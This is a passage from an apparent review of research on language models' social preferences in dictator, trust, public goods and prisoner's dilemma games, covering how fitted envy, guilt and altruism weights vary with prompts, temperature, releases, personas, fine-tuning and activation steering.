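The study doesn't establish what does explain it. One possibility is that splitting money with a passive recipient looks like a question about fairness, while a game with rounds, rules and running totals looks like a problem to solve. Models trained to reason through problems would then maximize their own score. That would fit the behavior of o3-mini and o4-mini, which kept nearly everything in the two-mover games of Lu and colleagues. The partner may also matter, because a model could see a partner that follows an announced rule, such as contributing 5 in every round, more as part of the game than as a person with something to gain. Abels and colleagues suggest varying the number of competing objectives separately from how the outcomes are presented,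 because the games and the elicitation tasks differ in both.

### Why even splits don't require inequality aversion

Near-zero inequality weights seem to contradict the many even splits in dictator experiments, from which researchers have inferred strong guilt. Part of the contradiction comes from the formulas. If the inequality weight is expressed relative to money, the weights of Abels and colleagues convert to envy and guilt as follows:

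β = altruism weight + inequality weight

α = inequality weight − altruism weight

An altruism weight of 0.5 with no inequality weight gives β = 0.5 and α = −0.5. A dictator begins to give half at this value of β, where every gift up to $50 is equally good to the dictator. A tiny dislike of inequality, or a habit of dividing things equally, is then enough to produce a $50 gift every time. A researcher who sees only one-for-one splits and assumes that α can't be negative would report a β above 0.5 and call it inequality aversion.

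Changing the price of giving can distinguish dictators who give the same amount in the ordinary game. A dictator with an altruism weight of 0.5 and an inequality weight of 0.02 gives $50 in that game, as does one with β = 0.6 and α = 0. If each dollar given up becomes $4 for the other player, the first gives up all $100 and the second gives up only $20. The elicitation tasks include many such prices.

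The games could also have revealed a dislike of inequality, because some scenarios started one player 10 or 30 tokens ahead. In the public goods example above, a player loses 0.3 tokens for each token it contributes, and its lead shrinks by 1.2. A player who is far ahead and has no altruism should therefore contribute everything if its inequality weight is above 0.25. The near-zero estimates of this weight suggest that the models largely ignored the head starts.

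The conversion explains how the elicitation results can agree with even splits, but it doesn't explain the results from the games. Altruism and inequality weights near zero give a β near zero, and a dictator with that β keeps the whole $100. Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 might do so, as Gemma 3 did in Cook and colleagues' study, but their even-handed answers in the elicitation tasks suggest otherwise. No model appears both in this study and in the earlier dictator experiments, so some of the disagreement may come from differences between models. GPT-4o kept cooperating when it moved second, with a β above roughly 0.56, so playing a game with another player doesn't make every model selfish.

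### Predicting one dilemma from another

Estimates from the three games agree much more closely with one another than with those from the elicitation tasks. For models without instructions, the estimated altruism and inequality weights are near zero in all three games. The formal test of cross-game transfer used models that had received instructions. Abels and colleagues wrote 24 persona prompts that instructed a model what to care about, such as only its own payoff, or equality and the environment together. One of the 24 instructed the model to care about none of these things, so 23 had a defined target.

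For each of the 23, they fitted the model in one game and used its parameters to predict choices in the other two. They transferred the weights on money, inequality and the environment, and the estimates of choice noise, lapses and planning. The benchmark was a player that had exactly the instructed preferences, planned perfectly and almost never made a mistake. The transferred model was fitted only to choices in another game, without using the instructions.

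The transferred model did well against it on most measures:

- It picked the most likely action correctly more often than the benchmark in most comparisons, including every transfer to the collective-risk dilemma. It did slightly worse when predicting the common-pool game for Qwen, and when going from the common-pool game to the public goods game for Muse.
- It always gave a higher probability to the choices that the models actually made.
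- It was less reliable on the overall outcomes, meaning the balance of money, inequality and environmental effects that the choices led to. Predictions from the common-pool game to the public goods game were worse than the benchmark's for all three models.

The transferred model's advantage in predicted probabilities is less impressive than it sounds, as Abels and colleagues acknowledge. A model of a player that almost never makes mistakes gives almost no probability to any action but the best one. With the sharpness they use for such players, an action that earns one token less than the best one has a predicted probability of about e^−1000. The transferred model could therefore score better just by allowing for some noise. Accuracy is a fairer comparison because it depends only on which action each model predicts as most likely.

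A benchmark that combines the instructed preferences with the noise transferred from the other game would help. If the transferred model still predicted better, its advantage would have to come from the transferred preferences. A similar test within a single game fixed the preferences at their instructed values and fitted only the noise and planning. This predicted unseen choices worse than fitting everything together, which suggests that the estimated preferences carry information beyond the instructions.

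The collective-risk dilemma was the best source of predictions. For all three models and on every measure, parameters fitted there predicted each of the other games better than parameters from the remaining game did. Abels and colleagues suggest that it shares features with both, since contributing costs something immediately, as in the public goods game, and can prevent a shared loss, as in the common-pool game. The range of incentives may also help. A selfish player in the collective-risk dilemma should cover a shortfall of d tokens if d is less than

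10 × probability of loss × share lost

The right side ranges from 0.25 to 9 across the scenarios, so the same selfish player contributes in some and keeps everything in others. In a one-round public goods game with no environmental stakes, that player contributes nothing in any scenario, so its choices reveal little about the parameters.

Personas also affect how to read the agreement between games. Abels and colleagues found that estimates from one game correlated with estimates from another about as strongly as the instructions did, and sometimes more strongly. The correlations for elicitation estimates were generally weaker, especially for the weights on money and the environment. Because these correlations are across personas, they can arise even if a model has no consistent preferences of its own. A model instructed to care only about others will look more altruistic in every game than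 one instructed to care only about itself. The transfer results therefore show that the models carry out an instruction in a similar way in different dilemmas, but are weaker evidence of what the models do with no instruction.

In the instructed cases, the inequality estimates from two games usually agreed more closely with each other than with the instructions. This is a hint that the models were doing more than following instructions. Their departures from the instructions seem to recur from game to game, which would be surprising if they were just noise. Muse showed this pattern less consistently than Gemma and Qwen, and its parameters also transferred worst.

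These results all come from short games in which the model knew its partners' rules. Announcing the rules makes the estimates cleaner, because the researcher doesn't have to guess what the model expected, but most real partners don't announce their strategies. When a model has to guess, a wrong guess can look like a preference, as in the trust game, where GPT-4o overestimated how many people would share. Each game was also described in only one way, as a contribution to a community or as effort on a community resource. Abels and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks, so we can't compare the gap between elicitation and games with a human one. Blanco and colleagues found weak results for individuals, which suggests that people would show a gap too, though perhaps not one that runs from equal concern for a stranger to almost none.

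## Whether the estimates survive resampling, temperature, rewording and new versions

Preference parameters that transfer perfectly from one game to another may still hold only for one wording of the prompts or one release of the model. The random draw behind each answer, the decoding temperature, the wording of the prompt and the version of the model can all vary while the payoffs stay the same.

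### Repeated answers to one prompt

Answers to a fixed prompt sometimes hardly vary. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had six models play matching pennies, where two players each pick one of two actions at the same time. One player earns more if the actions match and the other earns more if they differ, so a predictable player loses money and both should randomize.

Foster wrote 12 versions of each prompt, changing only the letters that named the actions and the order of the actions, and sent each version to the open models 40 times. In 72 of these prompts, one of Gemma 4's prizes was larger than the others. When Gemma 4 reasoned before answering, it chose the same action in all 40 replies to 65 of them. When the prizes favored neither action, it chose whichever came first in all 1,440 replies. Each action came first in half of the prompts, so Gemma 4's pooled share for each was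 exactly 50 percent, the same as for a player who tosses a fair coin.

Pooling different prompts can mislead in the dictator game, as it can in matching pennies. Cook and colleagues found that several models' offers had one peak near zero and another near half the pot. For Mistral Small 3.1, differences between prompts explain 89 percent of the variation in offers, so little of the spread comes from the model being generous on some draws and selfish on others. The standard errors imply that its answers to the same prompt typically differ by only about 6 percent of the pot.

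A single fitted parameter describes a two-peaked distribution badly. Suppose a model can give any multiple of $10 up to $50, and gives $50 in 70 runs and nothing in the other 30. With the choice noise λ set to 10, the maximum likelihood estimate of β is 0.69. A player with that β would give $50 in 35 percent of runs, nothing in 5 percent, and an in-between amount in 60 percent, though the model never gave an in-between amount. The estimate depends only on the average gift, $35, so a model that gave $30 half of the time and $40 the other half would get the same β.

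Human gifts also have peaks. *Can Machines Think Like Humans?* (Ma, 2024) reports that about 36 percent of people give nothing, 17 percent give half and 5 percent give everything, with the rest spread out in between. Ma ran 10,000 dictator trials on each of ten models, mostly from 2024. Most of the models usually gave either nothing or half, and much less often an amount in between. Each trial used a new persona, stake, temperature and description of the recipient, so resampling alone didn't produce these peaks.

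When human data show two peaks, an economist can ask the same people to play again and check whether those who gave nothing still give nothing. Repeated answers from one model don't allow this check. If the wording determines which peak an answer falls in, a researcher can fit a separate β for each wording. If both peaks appear under the same wording, the researcher can fit two values of β and a probability for each, but can't know in advance which value the next answer will follow.

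### Temperature

When the answer is a single token, decoding temperature should change the choice noise but not the preferences, as explained earlier. A higher temperature can still move the average gift in either direction. It raises the average for a dictator that almost always gives nothing, because that dictator can only err upward, and lowers it for one that almost always gives half and rarely gives more, because its errors are mostly downward.

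Ma varied the temperature at random between 0 and 1 from trial to trial. Llama models gave significantly more at higher temperatures, and GPT-4o gave less. Two models with stable but different preferences could produce this inconsistency, though Ma treats it as a reason to doubt how reliable and interpretable these simulated players are. Ma's regressions predict the size of the gift and don't fit a utility function, so they can't show whether the preferences changed.

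Ma also kept only the trials in which the model calculated both players' payoffs correctly, which were 96 percent of trials for GPT-4o but only 40 percent for Llama 3.1 (8B). If a higher temperature causes more arithmetic mistakes, the trials kept at high and low temperatures may differ in more than temperature.

Foster varied the temperature from 0.25 to 2 for open models that answered with one letter. As the formula predicts, higher temperatures moved their choices closer to even odds. In a separate task, the prompt told the model to choose one letter with a stated probability, such as one third. When the two probabilities were unequal, Gemma 4 picked the letter with the higher stated probability in all 23,040 of its one-letter answers at the temperatures Foster kept. The gap between the two letters' scores was evidently so large that temperature made no visible difference.

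*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) examined how models rank countries and other outcomes, and found that temperature and paraphrasing mattered much less than the task in which the model chose. Neither this study nor Foster's measured social preferences, and Ma's didn't estimate envy or guilt at each temperature. A researcher would have to refit an estimate at each temperature to check whether it survives the change.

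### Adviser, partner or Player A

Cook and colleagues described the dictator game from three points of view. One prompt had the model divide a pot with the user ("offer to me"). Another told the model that it was Player A in a bargaining game with Player B. The third asked the model to help Player A decide in the same game. The table shows approximate average offers as a percentage of the pot, calculated from their regressions, for prompts that did not ask for an explanation.

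| Model | Advises Player A | Divides a pot with the user | Plays as Player A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1 | 46 | 45 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 44 | 49 | 49 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1 | 16 | 44 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6 | 29 | 51 |
| OLMo 2 | 53 | 51 | 54 |
| Phi 4 | 52 | 54 | 45 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30 | 36 | 44 |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35 | 34 | 47 |

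Mistral Small 3.1 recommends giving about 1 percent as an adviser and gives 44 percent as Player A. The two prompts differ in more than point of view, because the adviser's prompt also says that Player A's objective is to get as many points as possible. An adviser that follows this objective should recommend giving zero, however much it would give as Player A.

The other two prompts don't state an objective, yet Mistral Small 3.1 gives 16 percent to the user in one and 44 percent to an anonymous Player B in the other. The prompts also differ in whether they mention a bargaining game. The other Mistral Small model also gives more as Player A than when it divides a pot with the user, but Llama 4 Maverick and Phi 4 give less.

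The difference is large enough that a researcher would conclude the same model has strong guilt, or aversion to being ahead, under one prompt but not the other. The published parameters for Mistral Small 3.1 imply an average offer of about 43 percent, so they seem to describe the Player A prompt. A model that offers an average of 16 percent must have a β below 0.5, because at β = 0.5 it would choose each offer up to half equally often and average at least 25 percent.

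### The same payoffs in another story

Cook and colleagues also hid the dictator game inside other situations, a technique they call prompt masking. In one, the user has Japanese yen to exchange and can offer an acquaintance a discount on them. If the acquaintance refuses, the user exchanges the yen elsewhere for their full value, so a 30 percent discount has the same effect on both people's money as a 30 percent gift. Two other versions involve a landlord who can offer a tenant lower rent and loses nothing if the tenant refuses. One asks the model to advise the landlord, and the other asks it to predict the landlord's offer. The table compares these versions with the adviser's prompt, again for models that did not have to explain their answers.

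| Model | Plain game | Discount on yen | Rent reduction, two versions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 | 53% | 39% | 22% and 6% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 53% | 16% and 6% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 30% | 16% | 23% and 23% |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 35% | 13% | 26% and 28% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 13% and 12% |

OLMo 2 gave about half from all three points of view in the plain game, but much less when the money took the form of rent. In another version, a currency trader could offer a discount to a bank or other large buyer. Both Llama 4 models offered nothing in that version or in the yen versions. Replacing the acquaintance with a best friend did not significantly change the yen discount for any of the five models in the table, which is surprising if the offers reflect concern for the person who benefits.

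A model could reasonably treat these situations differently, since few people would call it selfish to sell yen at the market rate, but many would disapprove of a dictator who keeps all $100. Krupka and Weber's norm formula allows for this difference, but a function of payoffs alone can't describe OLMo 2 or Phi 4 across these prompts.

Cook and colleagues suspect that masking works partly because the models no longer associate the problem with academic research on these games. If so, some of the generosity in the plain dictator game reproduces what people do in experiments. Gemma 3 moved in the opposite direction, from giving nothing to giving about an eighth of the rent. Its answers in the plain game justified giving nothing as rational self-interest, which suggests that they also reflected research on the game, but from a different part of the literature.

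### Larger and smaller stakes

Under the Fehr-Schmidt formula, multiplying every payoff by the same number doesn't change which option the player prefers. The dictator offers reported by Cook and colleagues fit this prediction, but many of the ultimatum offers in Araujo and Uhlig's experiment changed with the size of the pot.

Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, tested the prediction in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. Five commercial models played against copies of themselves, with the payoffs scaled by one of ten factors from 0.01 to 1,000. Every model's cooperation rate changed with the stakes.

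| Model | Lowest cooperation rate | Highest cooperation rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

Choice noise could explain part of this. If a player's preferences and λ stay the same while the stakes shrink, the differences in utility become small compared with the noise, and the player should choose each option about half the time. But Grok mostly cooperated at ordinary stakes and mostly defected at the smallest ones, so noise alone doesn't explain the change.

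The largest changes occurred where the payoffs were fractions, and for larger payoffs there was no consistent pattern across models. Han and colleagues can't tell whether the size of the numbers matters or how they are written in the prompt. This may be why their results differ from those of Cook and colleagues. Han and colleagues' games also described the payoffs as penalties in a criminal interrogation, and each player received a line saying that it was cooperative or selfish, so the results are weaker evidence about how a model behaves without such a line.

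Han and colleagues repeated the experiment in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. In every model, the effect of the stakes was about twice as large in some languages as in others. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the Chinese and Arabic prompts list penalties but ask the player to maximize a reward.

### Trust in one round and in six

*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model's trust stays the same when the length of the game changes. Each player started with 12 points. The first could send 0, 4, 8 or 12 of them, and the points sent were tripled before the second player received them. One version had a single round, and another had six rounds with the same partner. In a third, the players rolled a die after each round and stopped early if it showed a six.

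Ou and colleagues queried ChatGPT-4, Claude and Bard through their public websites between November 2023 and January 2024. When the prompt told Claude to play selfishly, it sent 20 percent of its points in the single-round game, 66 percent in the first round of the six-round game and 18 percent in the first round of the version whose length depended on a die. A selfish player has a reason to send more in a longer game, since it may earn the partner's trust. Most of that reason remains in the die version, which lasts about four rounds on average, yet Claude sent slightly less there than in the single-round game. In the six-round game, the selfish Claude that received the points returned nothing, so the selfish Claude that sent them lost what it sent.

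Reciprocity was also unstable. When human receivers returned 10 percentage points more, the senders sent about 14 points more in the next round. After the same increase, Claude without a persona sent about 2 points less in the six-round game and about 1 point less in the version with the die. When the sender had sent more, Bard as the receiver returned slightly more in the six-round game but less in the version with the die. A reciprocity parameter fitted to Bard's returns would therefore have opposite signs in two games that differ only in how they end.

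Some of this instability may come from how Ou and colleagues collected the answers. They asked each model to play both roles, and a single request produced 30 one-round games or five longer ones, so earlier games could influence later ones. ChatGPT-4 reacted to its partner more consistently when it had a selfish or an unselfish persona. In the one-round game, the amounts sent by the human comparison group, 82 women from an earlier experiment, varied twice as much as those sent by any of the models.

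### The task around the choice

A deployed model usually makes choices while doing another task. Trhlik and colleagues had five models choose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, and compared these choices with the ones the models made when asked directly. In one experiment, the models ranked 15 countries on six qualities, such as how interesting their culture is. The rankings differed significantly in 37 percent of 300 comparisons between pairs of contexts. Stronger models weren't more stable, since the rankings differed in 33 of 60 comparisons for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 15 of 60 for Llama 3.1 (8B).

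In another experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had the models compare 50 outcomes and used the comparisons to estimate exchange rates, such as how many lives in one region are worth one life in another. The ranking of broad categories stayed roughly the same across contexts, but the median exchange rate changed by a factor of 2.47.

A change of that size would matter a lot for social preferences. A player with β = 0.4 who is ahead values a dollar for the other player at 67 cents of its own money. Multiplying that by 2.47 gives $1.65, which corresponds to a β of 0.62, so a dictator who gave nothing would now give half. But the experiment didn't involve choices about the model's own money. A model writing a Reddit post may also reasonably choose what it expects a Reddit user to write, which reveals little about how it would divide money.

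### New releases

Cook and colleagues tested two successive releases of one model, Mistral Small 3.1 and 3.2, which have the same number of parameters. The newer release gave more under all three prompts, by 5 to 13 percent of the pot, and still gave least as an adviser and most as Player A. The minimum β from the earlier calculation, which assumes no envy, rose from 0.70 to 0.90. Changing the prompt moved both releases' offers by more than 40 points, several times as much as the update did.

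A researcher who used only the Player A prompt would also miss most of the differences between the three Phi 4 models, two of which Microsoft gave extra training in reasoning. All three offer 44 to 47 percent as Player A, but as advisers, Phi 4 recommends 52 percent, Phi 4 Reasoning 30 percent and Phi 4 Reasoning Plus 35 percent. The fitted parameters are similar, apparently because they follow the Player A offers. Models of different sizes from the same family can also differ, as the guilt estimates for Llama 4 Scout and the larger Llama 4 Maverick showed.

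The results for the August and November 2024 versions of GPT-4o roughly agree, but they come from different games and prompts, so they don't show how much of the agreement is due to the model staying the same. A direct test would run one set of prompts on successive releases and refit the parameters each time. Two releases of Mistral Small are too few to show how much change is typical.

### A shifted preference or none

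The results on wording allow two interpretations. A model may have a stable preference that the context shifts, perhaps by changing which norm applies or whose interests count. Or it may have no preference apart from the context, and a fitted β would summarize its answers to one prompt. Offers would change with the prompt in either case, so the size of the change doesn't show which interpretation is right. People's choices also depend on the wording and the available options, as in List's experiment with dictators who could take money.

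The interpretations differ in what they predict for a new case. If context shifts a stable preference, the same change of wording should have a similar effect in similar situations, so measuring it once should help predict it elsewhere. The two Mistral Small releases roughly fit this pattern, since moving from adviser to Player A raises the offer by 43 points for one and 45 for the other. Trhlik and colleagues also found regular shifts, with all five models ranking countries of the Global South higher when writing a video script than when answering the bare question.

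Other results look less regular. Switching the role from adviser to Player A lowers Phi 4's offer by 7 points but raises Phi 4 Reasoning's by 14, even though Phi 4 Reasoning was made by training Phi 4 further. In the experiment by Han and colleagues, six of the ten pairs of models had negatively correlated responses to the stakes. But these comparisons are between models, and each model could still have its own stable preference and respond to wording in its own regular way.

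A stricter test would give the same model a second game. Mistral Small 3.1's offers imply a β below 0.5 when it divides a pot with the user and above 0.5 when it plays as Player A. If the wording shifts a preference, then under the same two wordings the model, as second player in a trust game, should return nothing to the user but return enough to Player B to leave both with the same amount. If it returns the same amount under both wordings, or changes in the opposite direction, the shift measured in the dictator game doesn't carry over and the researcher needs a new estimate for each prompt. Cook and colleagues fitted envy and guilt only to dictator offers, so their data can't show which would happen.

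## Changing a model's preferences by instruction, fine-tuning and internal steering

Mistral Small 3.1 gives far more as Player A than it recommends as an adviser, though nobody intended the difference. Researchers also change models' generosity on purpose, by telling a model what to value, fine-tuning it, or altering its internal activity while it answers. If they instill a known preference, a working estimator should recover it. The experiments also show what a fitted parameter depends on.

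A guilt parameter β of 0.6 could reflect a lasting disposition that the model brings to every game, a role that the prompt evokes (such as a fair-minded assistant), or a rule from the literature (such as "offer 40 to 50 percent") that the model repeats when it recognizes the game. A disposition should still be visible when the model is instructed to behave differently, whereas a role should change with the instructions. A repeated rule should have little effect in situations that don't resemble the original game.

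### Telling a model what to value

In 2023, John Horton told GPT-3 to care only about its own payoff, only about the total payoff or only about fairness, and then gave it choices from Charness and Rabin's experiments. The most capable version changed its choices to match the instruction. Horton did not fit a utility function to these choices, so his experiment did not test an estimator.

Abels and colleagues did test one, using the 23 personas with defined targets described earlier. Each persona put all its weight on money, inequality or the environment, or split it equally among two or all three. The inequality weight could be positive, for a player who dislikes gaps, or negative, for one who likes them. For personas that put weight on money, the altruism weight was 0, 0.5 or 1. The prompts expressed these priorities in words, without numbers.

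The correlation between the instructed and estimated weights, pooled over the three models, was 0.92 in the collective-risk dilemma, 0.89 in the public goods game, 0.87 in the common-pool dilemma and 0.83 in the elicitation tasks. The table shows average estimates for some of the targets.

| Weight | Instructed | Estimated from games | Estimated from elicitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altruism | 0 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
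| Altruism | 1 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Inequality | −1 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| Inequality | −0.5 | −0.27 | −0.34 |
| Inequality | 1 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Money | 0 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Money | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.29 |
| Money | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Money | 1 | 0.98 | 0.63 |

The estimates match the extreme targets almost exactly, except that elicitation underestimates a pure concern for money. They are less accurate for the middle values. In the games, the estimates for money weights of one third and one half are nearly identical. The correlation between targets and estimates can be high despite such errors. For example, if the targets were −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 and the estimates were −1, −0.27, 0, 0.27 and 1, the correlation would be 0.98, although two of the five estimates are about half as large as their targets.

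Some of the games are poor at distinguishing moderate altruism weights from extreme ones. In a one-round public goods game, the two returns on a token add up to more than one, so a contribution always gives the partner more than it costs the player. If both players' tokens count the same and nothing else is at stake, players with altruism weights of 0.5 and 1 both contribute everything. Only scenarios that pay the players at different rates, or that add an inequality or environmental motive, can separate the two. Abels and colleagues included such scenarios, but most choices probably indicate which side of a threshold a player is on better than how far they are from it.

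The models may also have followed the instructions imperfectly. "Give equal consideration to money and the environment" doesn't translate into a weight of exactly 0.5 on each, so an error in a persona experiment could come from either the estimator or the model's loose reading of its instructions. Buchanan and Foster avoided this problem by training a model toward a numerical target.

The estimates miss their targets in the direction of how the models behave when uninstructed, though. Without instructions, the models had a large environmental weight in elicitation and almost none in the common-pool dilemma. When told to ignore the environment, they still had an average environmental weight of 0.21 in elicitation, compared with 0.03 in the games. When told to care only about the environment, they had a weight of 0.42 in the common-pool dilemma, compared with 0.88 in the public goods game and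 0.99 in the collective-risk dilemma.

This pattern could come from a default preference that the instructions don't fully override, or from an estimator that is biased in the same direction for every persona in a given task. Simulating players with an environmental weight of 1 would help tell these apart, because an estimate near 0.4 for them in the common-pool dilemma would suggest that the estimator is biased.

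Without instructions, the models' estimated altruism was close to zero in every game. When a persona prompt asked for altruism, the estimate from the same games rose to 0.93. The games therefore allow a model to act generously, and the method can detect it when it does.

### Personas that only describe a person

Cook and colleagues tried a less direct instruction. They asked seven models to play the dictator game as each of 60 fictional people drawn from Nemotron-Personas, an NVIDIA dataset that follows US demographics. One persona was a 54-year-old secretary with Southern charm and an occasional competitive streak. The descriptions covered age, education, work and character, but didn't say how much the person cared about other people's money.

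Differences between the 60 people explained about two thirds of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but only 1 to 6 percent in each of the other six models. Gemma 3 gave nothing without a persona and something with one, though it gave less if the person had studied business, education or a technical subject. Its offers also differed by about 18 percent of the pot depending on whether the persona description appeared in the system message (the standing instructions) or in the user's message.

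Other models changed their explanations more than their offers. Mistral Small 3.1, playing an accountant called Kathleen, offered 45 percent and justified it by citing balance, risk and professional values. The model probably offered its usual amount and described it in an accountant's vocabulary, so a researcher who read only the explanation might wrongly conclude that it had taken on an accountant's preferences.

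Even describing values directly doesn't always change a model's choices as intended. Lu and colleagues changed only GPT-4o's system message, which described the model either as purely self-interested or as balancing self-interest with the Kantian question of what would happen if everyone acted alike. GPT-4o cooperated at high rates under both descriptions, and its choices did not follow the payoffs in the way either description implies. The models that Abels and colleagues used followed instructions better, possibly because they are newer, but the two experiments also differed in their games and wording.

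### Training on 400 prisoner's dilemmas

Because prompts had not worked, Lu and colleagues turned to fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on new examples and changes its weights. They trained one copy of GPT-4o to be selfish and another to be moral. The selfish utility function contains only the player's own payoff, while the moral one is the *homo moralis* formula with κ = 0.5, which weighs self-interest and the Kantian motive equally.

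Each copy received 400 examples, all sequential prisoner's dilemmas with different payoffs. Each example contained a description of the player's goals, a question and a worked answer. A program produced the answers by calculating the best strategy for the utility function, assuming that other players cooperate as often as people did in van Leeuwen and Alger's experiment.

In one example, each player gets 81 points if both cooperate and 38 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 34 and the other gets 90. The selfish answer works backward from the second move:

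- After the other player cooperates, defecting earns 90 and cooperating earns 81, so the player defects.
- After the other player defects, defecting earns 38 and cooperating earns 34, so the player defects.
- As the first mover, the player expects 28 percent of people to return cooperation and 11 percent to cooperate after a defection. Cooperating earns 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2 points on average, and defecting earns 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7, so the player cooperates.

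With the same payoffs, the moral function also favors cooperating first, but it favors returning cooperation too. If everyone did both, each would get 81 points, whereas if everyone cooperated when moving first but defected when moving second, each would average 62 over the two roles.

For 80 percent of the examples, Lu and colleagues kept only payoffs for which the target player's best strategy differed from that of players with other motives, such as altruism or inequity aversion. They then gave both copies the same 18 scenarios as the original model and re-estimated the parameters. Each target in the table is the value used to generate the training answers.

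| Parameter | Original GPT-4o | Selfish copy: target | Selfish copy: estimate | Moral copy: target | Moral copy: estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Envy α | 0.04 | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.01 |
| Guilt β | 0.61 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Kantian weight κ | 0.05 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Choice noise λ | 1.77 | Not set | 4.53 | Not set | 2.41 |

The moral copy's Kantian weight came close to its target, and guilt fell in both copies, though not to zero. But the selfish copy's Kantian weight rose when it should have fallen.

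In the prisoner's dilemma, the selfish copy never returned cooperation, which the original model had done in 98 percent of runs, but it always cooperated when it moved first. It did so even in the scenario with 45 points for mutual cooperation, though by its own guesses about other players, cooperating first would earn about 28 points on average and defecting 50. Lu and colleagues suspect that their filter selected too many payoffs for which a selfish player should cooperate first, and the model may have learned to do so every time.

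A positive κ fits this habit, because each player would average 50 points in that scenario if everyone cooperated first and then defected, but 15 if everyone always defected. The positive estimate therefore probably reflects a habit left over from the training examples rather than a moral motive. Lu and colleagues offer a different explanation, that κ is hard to estimate when a player's guesses about others resemble its own strategy.

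### What the training changed in other tasks

The copies never saw a trust or ultimatum game in training. A selfish trustee should always keep the money, but the selfish copy shared it in 55 percent of runs. It shared in 24 to 40 percent of runs when keeping the money would have earned it 80 points, and in 66 to 82 percent when it would have earned 90. No single value of the guilt parameter β produces both patterns, because sharing in fewer than half of runs when the choice is 80 points or 70 each requires a β below 0.17, while sharing in most runs when the choice is 90 points or 50 each requires a β above 0.5.

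In the ultimatum game, a selfish responder accepts any offer above the 10 points it gets from rejecting. The selfish copy accepted 30 points in 96 percent of runs, 25 points in 24 percent and 15 points in none. The original GPT-4o accepted 15 points about half the time, so training the model to be selfish made it reject more often. Accepting 30 and rejecting 25 implies an envy parameter between 0.3 and 0.5, but the estimate pooled across the games is −0.03. The moral copy accepted 49 percent of unequal offers, although its utility function gives it no reason to reject money.

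Lu and colleagues also tested the trained copies on two tasks unlike the training games. In the first, an autonomous car must either swerve and kill its passengers or stay on course and kill 20 pedestrians. The selfish copy rated its likelihood of buying a car that saves the most lives at an average of 20 out of 100 when riding with a family member and 87.5 when riding with a coworker. The moral copy's rating was about 66 in both cases. Lu and colleagues take this as evidence that the trained preferences carried over. But the buyer is a passenger in both cases, so a selfish buyer should want the car that protects its passengers, yet the selfish copy's interest in that car was 0 with family and about 1 with a coworker.

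In the second task, two copies repeatedly set prices for competing products. Firms that ignore each other's profit would charge 1.47, and a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.93. A Kantian firm also considers what it would earn if both charged the same price. That profit is highest at 1.93, so the moral utility function implies higher prices than the selfish one, about 1.71 for each firm at κ = 0.5. But the moral copies charged less than the selfish copies, and when the prompt encouraged undercutting, they charged less than 1.47.

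The training affected the model's behavior on new tasks and made it better at resisting attempts to bypass its safety rules, but the utility function did not carry over intact. In the pricing game, the moral copy seems to follow a general idea that a good seller keeps prices low more than the formula that generated its examples. Each pair of copies played only three runs of 300 rounds per prompt, so the exact prices may not be reliable, but the direction of the effect is the opposite of what the formula predicts.

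### Control vectors

Researchers can also change a model's choices without retraining it. As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers passes a long list of numbers, called activations, to the next. Cook and colleagues recorded the activations for pairs of prompts that differed by a few words. In a typical pair, one prompt called the model "a rationally optimizing agent" and the other "a fair and equitable agent". Both then described the currency trader from the masked version of the dictator game.

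A control vector is the difference between the two sets of activations, taken over many pairs. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model answers pushes the answer toward self-interest, and subtracting it pushes the answer toward fairness. Cook and colleagues did this with Phi 4, Mistral Small 3.2, Gemma 3 and OLMo 2, sampling about 100 answers at each strength.

In the plain dictator game, stronger steering toward self-interest moved offers toward zero, and steering toward fairness moved them toward half. Gemma 3 made fair offers only when the steering was extreme. Cook and colleagues did not refit the envy and guilt parameters to the steered offers. A shift in offers from half to zero would move β, the guilt parameter, from above 0.5 to below it, but a model could also give less because it had become noisier or more inclined to name small numbers.

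### Features behind a gift

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* looks for smaller parts of the activations that affect giving in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a combination of a few features from a very large dictionary. A feature often corresponds to something recognizable, such as the idea of an equal split.

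Llama gave 49.1 percent of the money when told it was a "generous" decision maker and 22.1 percent when that one word was changed to "selfish". With neither word, it gave 46.4 percent. The researchers calculated these averages from the probabilities of Llama's possible answers, so random sampling doesn't affect them.

The researchers kept only features that differed in the same direction between the two conditions in all nine versions of the prompts, which varied the stakes and substituted synonyms. They selected the 2,048 strongest, which are 0.024 percent of the dictionary and lie mostly in the middle layers. To test whether these features cause the giving or only accompany it, they ran the generous prompt but replaced the values of some features with those recorded under the selfish prompt.

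Replacing 328 features that were active mostly on multi-step reasoning tasks, such as school mathematics, lowered giving by 10.3 percentage points. Replacing 327 features that were active mostly on quicker judgments, such as whether a review is positive, lowered it by 1.0 point, and replacing a random set of other selected features lowered it by 0.6. Together, the 655 features in the first two groups accounted for nearly all of the effect of replacing all 2,048.

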